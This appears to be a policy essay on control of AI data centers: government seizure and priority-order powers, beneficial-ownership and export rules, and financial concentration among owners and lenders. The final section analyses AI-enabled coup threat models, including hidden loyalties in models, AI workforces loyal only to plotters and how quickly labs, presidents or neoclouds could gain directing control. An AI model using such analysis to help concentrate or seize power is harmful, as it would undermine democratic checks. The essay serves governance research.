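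Even when a seizure is lawful, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for the private property it takes, including property it takes for a limited time. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the Army had taken over part of a warehouse that the company rented. The Court held that compensation for a short occupation could exceed that period's share of the long-term rent, because the tenant had to move out and still had years left on its lease. In *Kimball Laundry* (1949), the Army had taken a laundry for its own use, and the owner had to suspend its business. The Court allowed a claim for the lost value of the owner's customer routes.

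A neocloud whose site the government seized could cite both cases to seek more than rent. But it might wait years for the money, and having to pay compensation doesn't prevent the government from making a seizure that a statute allows.

The California court ruled against the Pentagon on free-speech grounds, finding that it had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI. A lab could make the same argument if officials used a rated order to take its machines after a public dispute, but it would have to show that the stated defense need was a pretext, and a court is likely to give the government some benefit of the doubt.

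### How China and Britain requisition property

China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 covers equipment, premises and facilities that organizations own or use, so it applies to servers a company rents as well as those it owns. Once the state has ordered mobilization, it can requisition this property if its own reserves are insufficient, and everyone must comply. The authorities must return the property afterwards and compensate direct economic losses, which probably exclude a lab's lost profits.

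On paper, this law is harder to invoke than the DPA. The Standing Committee of China's national legislature must first decide on mobilization, whereas the US government can issue a rated order without declaring an emergency. Once an order is issued, however, American companies are better protected because they can ask an independent court to stop it. Chinese companies have little prospect of that, and the Communist Party has other ways to direct them in peacetime.

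Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation. Ministers must show that an emergency threatens serious damage and that the powers are needed urgently. This power over property is broader than any in the DPA, but the regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them. They lapse after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike down regulations that violate human rights. Ministers did not use the power even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

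### A seized building still needs operators

When Truman seized the steel mills, his commerce secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the United States. The government had legal possession, but it couldn't make steel without the people who already worked there.

Police could occupy Larkfield in an hour, but they would lack the neocloud's administrator accounts and the lab's encryption keys. The Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies, but it does not prevent an engineer from resigning.

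This obstacle is smaller if the government only wants to run a model it already has, or one that anyone can download. It could hire another cloud company to wipe the servers and have them running again within weeks, or use the compute it already reserves. But replacing a model takes time even for a willing customer. The Pentagon expected to need longer than its own 180-day deadline to move its classified work off Claude.

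For these reasons, a government will usually get more use from a data center whose operator complies than from one without its staff. Priority and allocation orders work well because they leave the company's staff and systems in place and change only whom they serve.

### If an executive wants to stay in power

A president trying to entrench himself could use the same orders to take compute for surveillance of opponents, or to take it away from a lab, newspaper or state government that relied on it. The act leaves much to his judgment, since he needs to find only that a priority is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

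*The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have stretched that phrase to subsidize favored industries. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a recent case. Steering subsidies toward political allies is very different from using compute against opponents, but it shows how weakly the phrase limits a president.

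A neocloud's managers would have good reason to comply with an order first and let someone else object. A neocloud that obeys an unlawful order owes the displaced lab nothing, while willful refusal can bring a fine and up to a year in prison. Orders can also stay out of public view because the government sends them to suppliers as ordinary business documents.

The displaced lab can still ask a judge to stop the order, and judges can grant temporary relief within days. In the steel case, a district judge ruled against Truman in about three weeks, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills until the Supreme Court ruled, 55 days after the seizure. Anthropic waited almost six months for the California judgment and nearly seven for the appeals court's ruling. Someone using seized machines to monitor opponents before an election might need only a few weeks. An early order would therefore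 matter far more than a final victory, partly because it would give the neocloud's engineers a lawful reason to refuse to comply.

Congress can end the president's priority and allocation powers under the Defense Production Act (DPA) without passing a law, because they expire on December 11 unless it extends them. Repealing a permanent law would be much harder, because the president could veto the repeal and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Congress also controls the money for rated orders, though a president might use funds it has already approved.

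The main reform bill, H.R. 7688, would weaken one of these checks and add another. It passed a House committee 41-0 in April, and in June *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026) proposed attaching the reform to the annual defense bill. The reform would extend the act to September 2031, which would remove the regular threat of expiry, but it would let presidents use the priority powers only for a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

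The Congressional Research Service suggests that this could restrict the president's discretion. But the president declares national emergencies himself, as Trump did over energy in January 2025. A president who wanted Larkfield's machines could therefore meet the new condition by declaring an emergency, unless Congress also required its own approval after a short period, as Britain requires Parliament's.

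## How can an outsider trace who controls a data center?

Most of the contracts that divide control over a data center are private, and a government order to a neocloud may never become public. A journalist or local resident trying to find out who runs a site often starts with an unfamiliar company name on a deed or permit. Money-laundering law and securities law both have tests for finding the people behind such a company. An outsider who applied those tests to the company that owns Larkfield's chips would find its investors and managers, but not the neocloud or the lab.

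### Who counts as a beneficial owner?

A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls an asset held in someone else's name. The Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 US law against anonymous shell companies, counts individuals as a company's beneficial owners if they own or control at least 25% of it, or if they have "substantial control" over it, whatever their stake. Substantial control covers senior officers, anyone who can appoint or remove those officers or most of the board, and anyone with substantial influence over important decisions.

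Under a separate test in securities law, an investor beneficially owns a share in a public company if it can vote or sell the share, or direct its vote or sale. Anyone who beneficially owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares must normally report this publicly. Shares that an investor has the right to acquire within 60 days also count, so the TeraWulf shares that Google has the right to buy for one cent each would count if Google could buy them that soon.

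These tests give different results for Larkfield's leasing company. The pension fund owns 80% of the shares, but the act's test applies to individuals, and no single pensioner is likely to own a quarter of the company. The managing firm owns only 20%, but it holds all the votes, so the people who run it have substantial control. If the leasing company were public, the managing firm would have to report its stake, but the pension fund wouldn't because its shares carry no votes.

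Voting power is a good guide to who runs SpaceX, but it doesn't show who controls the use of its hardware. CII (2026), an association of large investors, noted in a letter before the company's listing that Elon Musk would hold a majority of the votes and so control the election of the entire board. However, Anthropic decides what runs on much of SpaceX's hardware.

### What US companies still have to report

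A rule that took effect in January 2024 required tens of millions of companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau. The Treasury stopped enforcing the rule against US companies in March 2025, and FinCEN made their exemption permanent in August 2026. FinCEN also announced it would delete the information US persons had already submitted.

Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state now have to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, and they have to report only the non-US ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* notes that foreign investment funds have to name only one non-US person with substantial control, if there is one.

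This makes the rule easy to avoid. If a sovereign wealth fund set up a Delaware company to buy Larkfield's chips, that company wouldn't have to report anyone. A Cayman Islands company that registered in Texas for the same purpose might have to.

The register was never open to the public, so outsiders lost less than these changes suggest. It also exempted most public companies and their wholly owned subsidiaries, and the exemption probably covered TeraWulf's landlord company at Lake Mariner. Banks must still identify the owners of companies that open accounts, but they don't publish what they find. Since February 2026, they can skip later checks unless they have reason to doubt the information or see a particular risk.

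### The 50% export rule

In September 2025 BIS, the US export control agency, issued a rule that extends export restrictions to a foreign company if parties on certain US restricted lists together own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that the rule follows the Treasury's "50% Rule" for sanctions.

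The White House suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year in November 2025 as part of an agreement with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027.

The rule restarts its count at each level of ownership, as Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, explains. Suppose two listed Chinese companies own 30% and 20% of a Singapore holding company, which owns half of a Malaysian neocloud. The listed companies' combined economic share of the neocloud is only

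(30% + 20%) × 50% = 25%

but the rule would still restrict the neocloud. The holding company reaches 50% and becomes restricted itself, so its entire stake in the neocloud counts. By contrast, if a single listed company owned 49% of the neocloud and could appoint its whole board, the rule wouldn't apply, because it measures ownership and not control. An exporter would have to treat the stake as a warning sign and investigate further.

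The rule also requires an exporter to get a license before shipping anything if it knows that a foreign company has listed owners but can't work out what percentage they own.

### Control that comes without shares

These tests all concern control over a company, as do the broader definition that CFIUS uses for foreign investment and the accounting test for consolidating a joint venture. But control at a data center often comes from a contract or from having a password.

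A tenant can have exclusive use of every machine on a site without owning any shares in the landlord. If a listed Chinese company rented a whole data center in Malaysia, there would be no ownership stake to count under the 50% rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on rented compute, closes much of this gap because it is based on who the customer is. Data centers must also check their customers' direct and indirect owners, though outsiders won't see the results.

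The Corporate Transparency Act excludes ordinary creditors from its definition of beneficial owner, including those whose loan terms restrict what the borrower can do. CoreWeave's lenders can block some new customers, but that doesn't make them beneficial owners of the company that holds the chips. The act also excludes employees whose control comes only from their jobs, unless they are senior officers. An engineer with an administrator account could cancel every computing job at Larkfield without being a beneficial owner.

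A company with no current ownership can gain control later through a guarantee. At Lake Mariner, Google's guarantee gives it shares in the landlord only if it pays a termination fee after a default. Google might then pass the 25% threshold, but it would already have decided whether to take over the building.

### Start with the site instead of the company

An outsider can trace control by starting with the physical site and looking for owners last. The first step is to list the layers: the land, power supply, building, chips, control plane and model. The next is to ask who can use each layer, stop it, redirect it to other work or another customer, sell it, or take it over.

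Each answer should include the event that lets a party act and how much notice it must give first. At Larkfield, one entry would be that the leasing company can take over the chips if the neocloud stops paying for them, after whatever notice their contract requires. It helps to record legal rights separately from physical ability, and to date each entry because contracts change. An unknown notice period should be left blank, so that it's clear which document to look for next.

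Ownership tests become useful once the list is complete. For example, if the neocloud has the strongest control over the machines, the outsider can ask who appoints its board.

### Which records to use

| Record | What it can show | Usual gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Land records | The landowner, mortgages and sometimes a short notice of a lease | The notice seldom includes the rent or takeover rights |
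| Lien registers | Lenders and lessors with claims on equipment | They may list only the lenders' agent, with no amounts and a vague description of the equipment |
| Building and environmental permits | The builder or operator, cooling equipment and backup generators | The applicant may be a contractor, and the tenant may not appear |
| Grid applications | How much power a developer wants, and when | Customers' names are often confidential, and many projects never go ahead |
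| Leases | Who may enter, end the lease, transfer it or take it over | Most are private, and public copies often omit prices and schedules |
| Securities filings | Debts, guarantees, large customers and some full contracts | Most private companies don't file, and public ones can leave customers unnamed |
| Rating reports | Loan terms, tenants and what happens after a default | They cover only rated debt, and many are available only to investors or subscribers |

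An outsider often needs to know the project company's name to find the right record. TeraWulf's Kentucky lease to Anthropic is in the name of Raylan Data LLC, so a search of local records for "TeraWulf" could miss it. A search for liens on chips should usually start in the state where the borrower is incorporated, often Delaware, rather than the state where the data center is.

The AI Now Institute (2026), a research group that supports local campaigns against data centers, helps maintain a public database of US developers and their private equity owners. The database is a good way to identify an unfamiliar developer's investors, but an outsider still needs the leases and loan agreements to see how control is divided at each site.

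A private company may also appear in other companies' records. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, counted 999 US securities filings that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, before Anthropic had published any of its own. Most came from investment funds listing their holdings. A few suppliers' filings were much more useful for tracing control, such as those that gave the price and notice period of SpaceX's contract and the length of TeraWulf's lease.

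Press releases can name customers that securities filings leave out. Broadcom's filing about its $29 billion guarantee refers only to "a customer", but its press release names the customer as Anthropic. CoreWeave announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic in April, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's securities filings for the year to mid-July.

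### Who controls Lake Mariner?

The table below applies the method to a finished building at Lake Mariner with AI XPV Platform's TPU racks inside.

| Test | Who is in control | What they can do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title to the building | Akela Data | End Fluidstack's lease | After a default, if Google doesn't step in |
| Title to the racks | AI XPV Platform | Reclaim the racks | After Anthropic defaults, if Broadcom doesn't take over the lease |
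| Equity | TeraWulf, Akela's parent | Replace Akela's managers | Today |
| Lease of the building | Fluidstack | Occupy the data halls and keep others out | Today, while it pays rent |
| Guarantee of the rent | Google | Take over the building lease | Within 30 days of an insolvency or a default that nobody cures |
| Backstop of the rack debt | Broadcom | Take over the rack lease or arrange a sale | After Anthropic defaults |
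| Loan on the building | TeraWulf's lenders | Seize and sell the building | After a default on the debt |
| Technical access | Anthropic for the jobs, Fluidstack for the machines | Change or stop the work | Today |

The eight tests identify eight different parties, and only Fluidstack appears twice. Technical access matters most if the concern is that a model will do harm in the near term, while the guarantee, the backstop and the loans matter more to whether Anthropic will still have the machines in three years.

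The last row is the least certain. Epoch AI reports that Fluidstack provides deployment and operating services as well as space, so its staff probably have access to the machines, while Anthropic presumably chooses the jobs. TeraWulf isn't a party to the contract between those two companies, so its filings don't establish how much notice Fluidstack would have to give before cutting Anthropic off.

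A 25% ownership threshold can exclude a company that has other ties to a data center. Google owns about 14% of Anthropic and has rights to about 14% of TeraWulf, so it falls below the threshold at both. Yet it could become the tenant of the building, and it helped design the chips inside.

### How a 90-day exit kept a contract private

US securities rules require public companies to file their material contracts, but generally exempt contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless the company's business is "substantially dependent" on them. On May 29, 2026, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its Anthropic agreement. At the price SpaceX had disclosed, a year of Anthropic's payments would equal about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

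SpaceX replied on June 1 that the agreements were ordinary business and that it didn't substantially depend on them. It said that it could easily reuse the capacity and that the 90-day exit was "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement", according to Cape Fear Advisors.

The argument about the exit is reasonable for assessing risk, since a company shouldn't count on income that could stop in three months. But it also means that a short exit clause, which gives SpaceX more power over Anthropic's compute, makes SpaceX less likely to have to publish the contract. The prospectus summarized the price, term and notice period, but an outsider tracing control would also need the full agreement to see any clauses that let SpaceX act faster.

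SpaceX went public on June 12 without filing the agreements. According to *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026), investors couldn't read its reasoning until July 13 because the SEC keeps letters containing such explanations confidential for at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect.

In July, Cape Fear Advisors wrongly predicted that any material change to the contract would appear in a SpaceX filing, because companies must report the amendment or end of a material agreement within four business days. By October, SpaceX and Anthropic had more than doubled the monthly fee and delayed the first possible exit, but SpaceX hadn't named Anthropic in any filing since its prospectus. Its August report said only that such contracts have an initial period of "a number of months". The duty to report amendments has the same exemption for ordinary business, so SpaceX's June argument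 would also cover the later changes. The new terms became public because Anthropic had to describe them when preparing its own stock market listing.

Those terms weaken SpaceX's argument about the exit, because it can no longer leave at any time on 90 days' notice. Its claim that it could easily find another customer still holds while compute is scarce.

### Signs that control has moved

A new tenant or operator is among the clearest signs that control has changed while ownership has stayed the same. If Google replaced Fluidstack at Lake Mariner, TeraWulf would probably tell its investors, and the land records might show a new notice of lease. At a site with no public company involved, the first clue could be a different name on an operating permit or in job advertisements for site staff. This is weaker evidence, because the old operator may have hired a contractor.

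Court records are the best place to look for trouble with a loan. A foreclosure notice, a request for a receiver or a bankruptcy filing can appear before the building or chips change hands. A new lender in the lien register is worth noting even if the old one just sold its loan, because the buyer may also have acquired votes on the borrower's customers and contracts.

Quarterly reports can show that a large customer has left. Companies must disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of revenue, though they don't have to name it. SpaceX's largest customer, reportedly Anthropic, provided 19.5% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 34.5% in the third. A sharp drop would suggest that Anthropic had given up machines or that SpaceX had taken them back, but outsiders would learn of it weeks after the quarter ended.

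A lab's customers might notice a loss of capacity sooner. Anthropic raised its usage limits for Claude in May, and The Next Web linked the increase to the SpaceX deal. Sudden cuts to those limits could mean that Anthropic had lost capacity or that demand had surged.

Control can also change on a date set in the contract, without any visible event. When the first non-cancelable period ends in January 2027, SpaceX will gain the right to take back, with 90 days' notice, some of the machines Anthropic uses. SpaceX will probably still have the same owners that day, and its machines will probably still be running the same Anthropic jobs.

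## Does dividing ownership from use disperse power or hide its concentration?

Eight parties can use, stop or take over some part of Lake Mariner, and none of them can do everything there alone. But Google has financial ties to the developer, the tenant and the lab there. The site can therefore be cited as evidence that dividing ownership from use is a safeguard that disperses power, or that it hides how few companies have that power.

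### Many owners or a few?

Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed to meet hyperscalers' extra demand for compute from 2025 to 2028. He concludes that ownership is becoming more dispersed. A new investor or landlord can often veto some decisions, such as a sale, so a company that wants to change a project has more people to persuade.

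Labs can also bypass a supplier that treats them badly. OpenAI no longer depends on Microsoft alone, and Anthropic leased its Kentucky site without a neocloud. Landlords can bypass neoclouds too. Measured AI reports that IREN, a former bitcoin miner, sells compute itself and now has Fluidstack as a customer.

The AI Now Institute argues instead that the boom entrenches private equity firms, technology companies and utilities that were already powerful. The institute is a campaigning organization, but the pattern of ownership partly supports its claim. *Data Centers*, a set of lecture slides by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), lists 20 companies that own data centers and rent them out, with 36.9 GW in total. Four investment firms (Blackstone, Brookfield, DigitalBridge and KKR) own all or part of nine of these companies, which have 14.9 GW, or 40% of the total. Treating the nine as independent would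 therefore understate how concentrated ownership is.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract relationships between organizations from more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs, and measures how often the same organizations recur. Some of the relationships form circles. For example, Microsoft invested in G42, which co-founded MGX, which invested in OpenAI, which agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

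Google had the most ties, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. To measure concentration, the researchers squared each company's share of the ties and added up the results. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equally connected companies that would be just as concentrated:

effective number = 1 ÷ sum of squared shares

For chips and computing the sum was 0.054, so the network of 740 companies was as concentrated as a network of about 18 equal companies. This was the most concentrated part of the industry that the study measured.

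These figures describe reported ties, not control. The search started from 36 model developers, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, so companies close to them are more likely to appear. A minor partnership can also count as much as a contract worth billions. The US military and federal agencies appear on the map far downstream, as buyers, although the government can order its suppliers to fill its orders first. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, and the share of ties held by the top 10% of companies has grown since 2022. But the effective number of companies has also grown, which suggests that concentration is falling.

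### Six names that keep coming back

| Party | Where it recurs | What it could do in more than one deal | Computing work it directs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Guarantor at five Fluidstack sites, part-owner of Anthropic, TPU designer | Take over several building leases if Fluidstack fails | Its own, on machines it owns or rents |
| Nvidia | Chip supplier, and an investor in, customer of or guarantor for several neoclouds | Favor some neoclouds when new chips are scarce | Its own, on machines it owns or rents |
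| Microsoft | Major customer of five of the six largest neoclouds, investor in OpenAI | Cut future orders from all five | Its own, on machines it owns or rents |
| Blue Owl | Main investor at Hyperion and Abilene | Influence who gets each campus if the tenant leaves | None |
| Apollo | Lead lender for Anthropic's TPUs, on a platform meant to exceed 20 GW | Set terms for later chip loans on the platform | None |
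| Blackstone | Partner in the same platform, owner or part-owner of the data center companies QTS and AirTrunk | Influence which tenants get those companies' free space | None |

Google has the clearest path to turning several small rights into control of several buildings. Fluidstack rents each site through a separate company, which should stop a failure at one from spreading. But all five sites depend on Fluidstack as operator, and Anthropic is its main customer. If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack might default everywhere at about the same time. According to Measured AI, the arrangement at Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and Abernathy, which together have 753 MW, includes a duty for Google to take over the lease. After such defaults, Google could hold the leases on more than seven times Larkfield's capacity, though it would still need rights to the chips.

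Nvidia's position is strong because it supplies chips to companies that it also invests in or buys from. It has invested about $2 billion each in CoreWeave and Nebius, and it agreed to buy $6.3 billion of compute from CoreWeave and $1.5 billion from Lambda. If CoreWeave fell out with Nvidia, it could lose the goodwill of its chip supplier, a shareholder and a customer at once. Measured AI notes that neoclouds backed by Nvidia have little incentive to install rival chips. This gives Nvidia influence over what they buy, but not over which jobs their customers run.

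Microsoft's spending decisions affect many companies, though they can sometimes replace it, as Nscale did with Anthropic in West Virginia.

Blue Owl put at least $5.6 billion of equity into data centers in 2025 and raised $64 billion of debt for them, according to The Information (2026). Its shares then fell 30% in less than two months. If Blue Owl ran short of money, some developers might struggle to finance their next campus, but Meta and Oracle would keep their leases on existing campuses.

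### Lending to ten sites isn't running them

Private credit, which here means loans from investment funds rather than banks, finances much of the construction. Van Nieuwerburgh's slides put the amount in data centers at $200 billion to $250 billion. They also estimate that the five largest private lenders have 60 to 70% of the market and the next ten have 20 to 25%. The slides name neither the lenders nor a source for these shares, which may describe private credit as a whole. Using the middle of each range and assuming equal lenders within each group, the sum of squared shares is

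5 × 0.13² + 10 × 0.0225² ≈ 0.090

The market would then be as concentrated as one with about 11 equal lenders, or fewer if one of the top five is much larger than the rest.

The Financial Stability Board's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) gives a comparable figure for Britain, where five managers hold more than half the assets of locally managed private credit funds. It also reports that AI-related companies accounted for 34% of private credit deals in 2025, twice their average over the previous five years. Leon's *Private Credit* (2026) lists the lenders Apollo, Ares and Blue Owl as heavily exposed to hyperscalers, and Blackstone, Brookfield and KKR as more diversified.

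A fund that has lent to ten sites like Larkfield could lose money on all of them if demand for AI falls, so the sites have a common exposure. They would come under common control only if all ten borrowers defaulted, the fund had enough votes among the lenders to each, and operators were willing to run the machines. At Hyperion, for example, the bond manager PIMCO bought nearly $18 billion of the project's $27.3 billion debt, about two-thirds. That holding could give PIMCO a decisive vote after a default, but it doesn't let PIMCO choose which computing jobs Meta runs.

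Lenders' shared exposure can still limit what gets built. Fortune (2026) reports a warning from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, that disappointing returns could make lenders suddenly pull back. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* adds that the vehicles behind these loans tie hyperscalers to insurers, banks and credit funds. If all these lenders stopped lending at once, new campuses would stall without anyone having decided to block them.

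The warning in Fortune also covers borrowers that pledge the same asset more than once. Two lenders might then each expect to take over the same chips, so adding up their claims would overstate how many chips lenders could control.

### Owners without control

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They defined control as the actual power to choose a company's directors. By that definition, managers controlled 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's assets, because no shareholder owned enough to challenge them. The largest shareholder in the telephone company AT&T, for example, owned less than 1%. Executives held the power in these companies even though ownership was divided among many thousands of shareholders.

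A retired teacher whose pension fund invests with Blue Owl likewise has a financial interest in Hyperion but no say in how it is run. A growing number of investors is therefore weak evidence that power is dispersed, unless those investors also get votes or vetoes.

The comparison works less well for the investment firms themselves. Blue Owl and Apollo are large and well advised, so they can negotiate for rights that AT&T's scattered shareholders never had. Control of the machines also passes to a different company. AT&T's managers owed duties to the company they worked for, whereas Oracle is a tenant at Abilene and owes its landlord little beyond what the lease requires.

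### Pyramids of power companies

Berle and Means also described how someone could control far more than they had paid for. The Van Sweringen brothers controlled eight railroads with over $2 billion in assets by investing less than $20 million. They used a pyramid, in which a holding company owns just enough votes to control the company below it, and another holding company controls the first in the same way.

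American electric utilities did this too. Suppose that voting shares supply 20% of the money at each level, with bonds and non-voting shares supplying the rest, and that half the votes are enough for control. The investment needed is then

assets × (20% × 50%)ⁿ

where n is the number of levels. With an operating company and two holding companies above it, $1 million could control $1 billion of power plants.

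By 1932 three groups controlled more than 40% of the private electricity industry. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 generally limited each holding company to a single connected system, eliminated the upper levels of holding-company pyramids, and barred holding companies from borrowing from the utilities they controlled. Congress repealed the act in 2005.

Hyperion relies on debt in a similar way, but its equity investors get much less control. Whoever controlled the top of a utility pyramid could appoint the people who ran the power plants, but Blue Owl can't appoint the people who run Meta's computers. Most households also had only one electricity supplier, whereas a lab can look for another computing supplier once its contract allows.

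A new law modeled on the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 would miss much of the control at AI data centers. The act covered anyone with at least 10% of a utility's votes and let regulators add others that had a controlling influence over its management. Google might reach the 10% threshold at TeraWulf if it used its rights to buy shares. Regulators would have to show that Google's guarantees or Meta's lease gave a controlling influence before they could count them.

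### What would someone need to seize power?

*AI-enabled coups*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the risks of advanced AI, names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. The scenario assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyberattack. Plotters might build an AI workforce that obeys only them, hide loyalties in a model, or keep powerful capabilities to themselves. All three methods require directing control, the power to decide what a model does and which work runs. A landlord or lender usually has only blocking control, the power to stop work or refuse to supply what it needs.

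Blocking control matters for regulation. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on work by Sastry and colleagues (2024), who argue that governments can regulate compute more easily than other parts of AI because they can detect, measure and withhold it, and because few companies produce it. The paper adds that cloud companies could verify what customers do and enforce rules against them.

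The obvious reply is that a power to stop compute isn't a power to use it. This is right about one site on one day, but less so when the blocker controls something that users can't get elsewhere. A chip supplier that refused every lab but one would in effect choose which lab could grow. If the world's stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a lab that uses 9% of it and gets no new chips would have

9% ÷ 3.3 ≈ 2.7%

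a year later, without losing a single machine. Blocking is therefore of limited use for a sudden seizure of power, but it could help a government or dominant supplier entrench itself by starving its rivals.

A veto protects against a plot only if its holder finds out in time. Contracts and encryption can keep a provider from seeing what a lab is doing, and Microsoft acted against the Israeli unit only after journalists exposed it. Having several suppliers protects a lab from a supplier that abuses its position, but it would also help the lab's leaders carry on if one supplier tried to stop them.

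Some people who lack directing control today could gain it in a crisis, but they would need machines, a model, and staff with the right passwords. The times below are rough estimates of how long this would take at a site like Larkfield.

| Who | What they already have | What they still need | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of a lab that rents machines | A model, staff and the right to use the machines | Staff who obey, and suppliers that don't intervene | Hours |
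| Leaders of Google | A model, staff, chips and many of the buildings | Staff who obey | Hours |
| Managers of a neocloud | Machines and the control plane | A usable model, and a willingness to break contracts | Days |
| A president | Emergency powers and police | A model, and an operator that complies | Days to weeks |
| A lender to many sites | Claims that take effect after a default | Defaults, a new operator and a model | Months |

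Dividing ownership from use mostly slows lenders and nominal owners, who aren't on Forethought's list of likely plotters. It does little to slow a lab's leaders, because they never needed to own the chips. A president would also gain little from seizing ownership, since giving the operator an order is faster. Many independent operators, whose staff are able and willing to refuse orders, would therefore be a better safeguard against a president than many independent owners.
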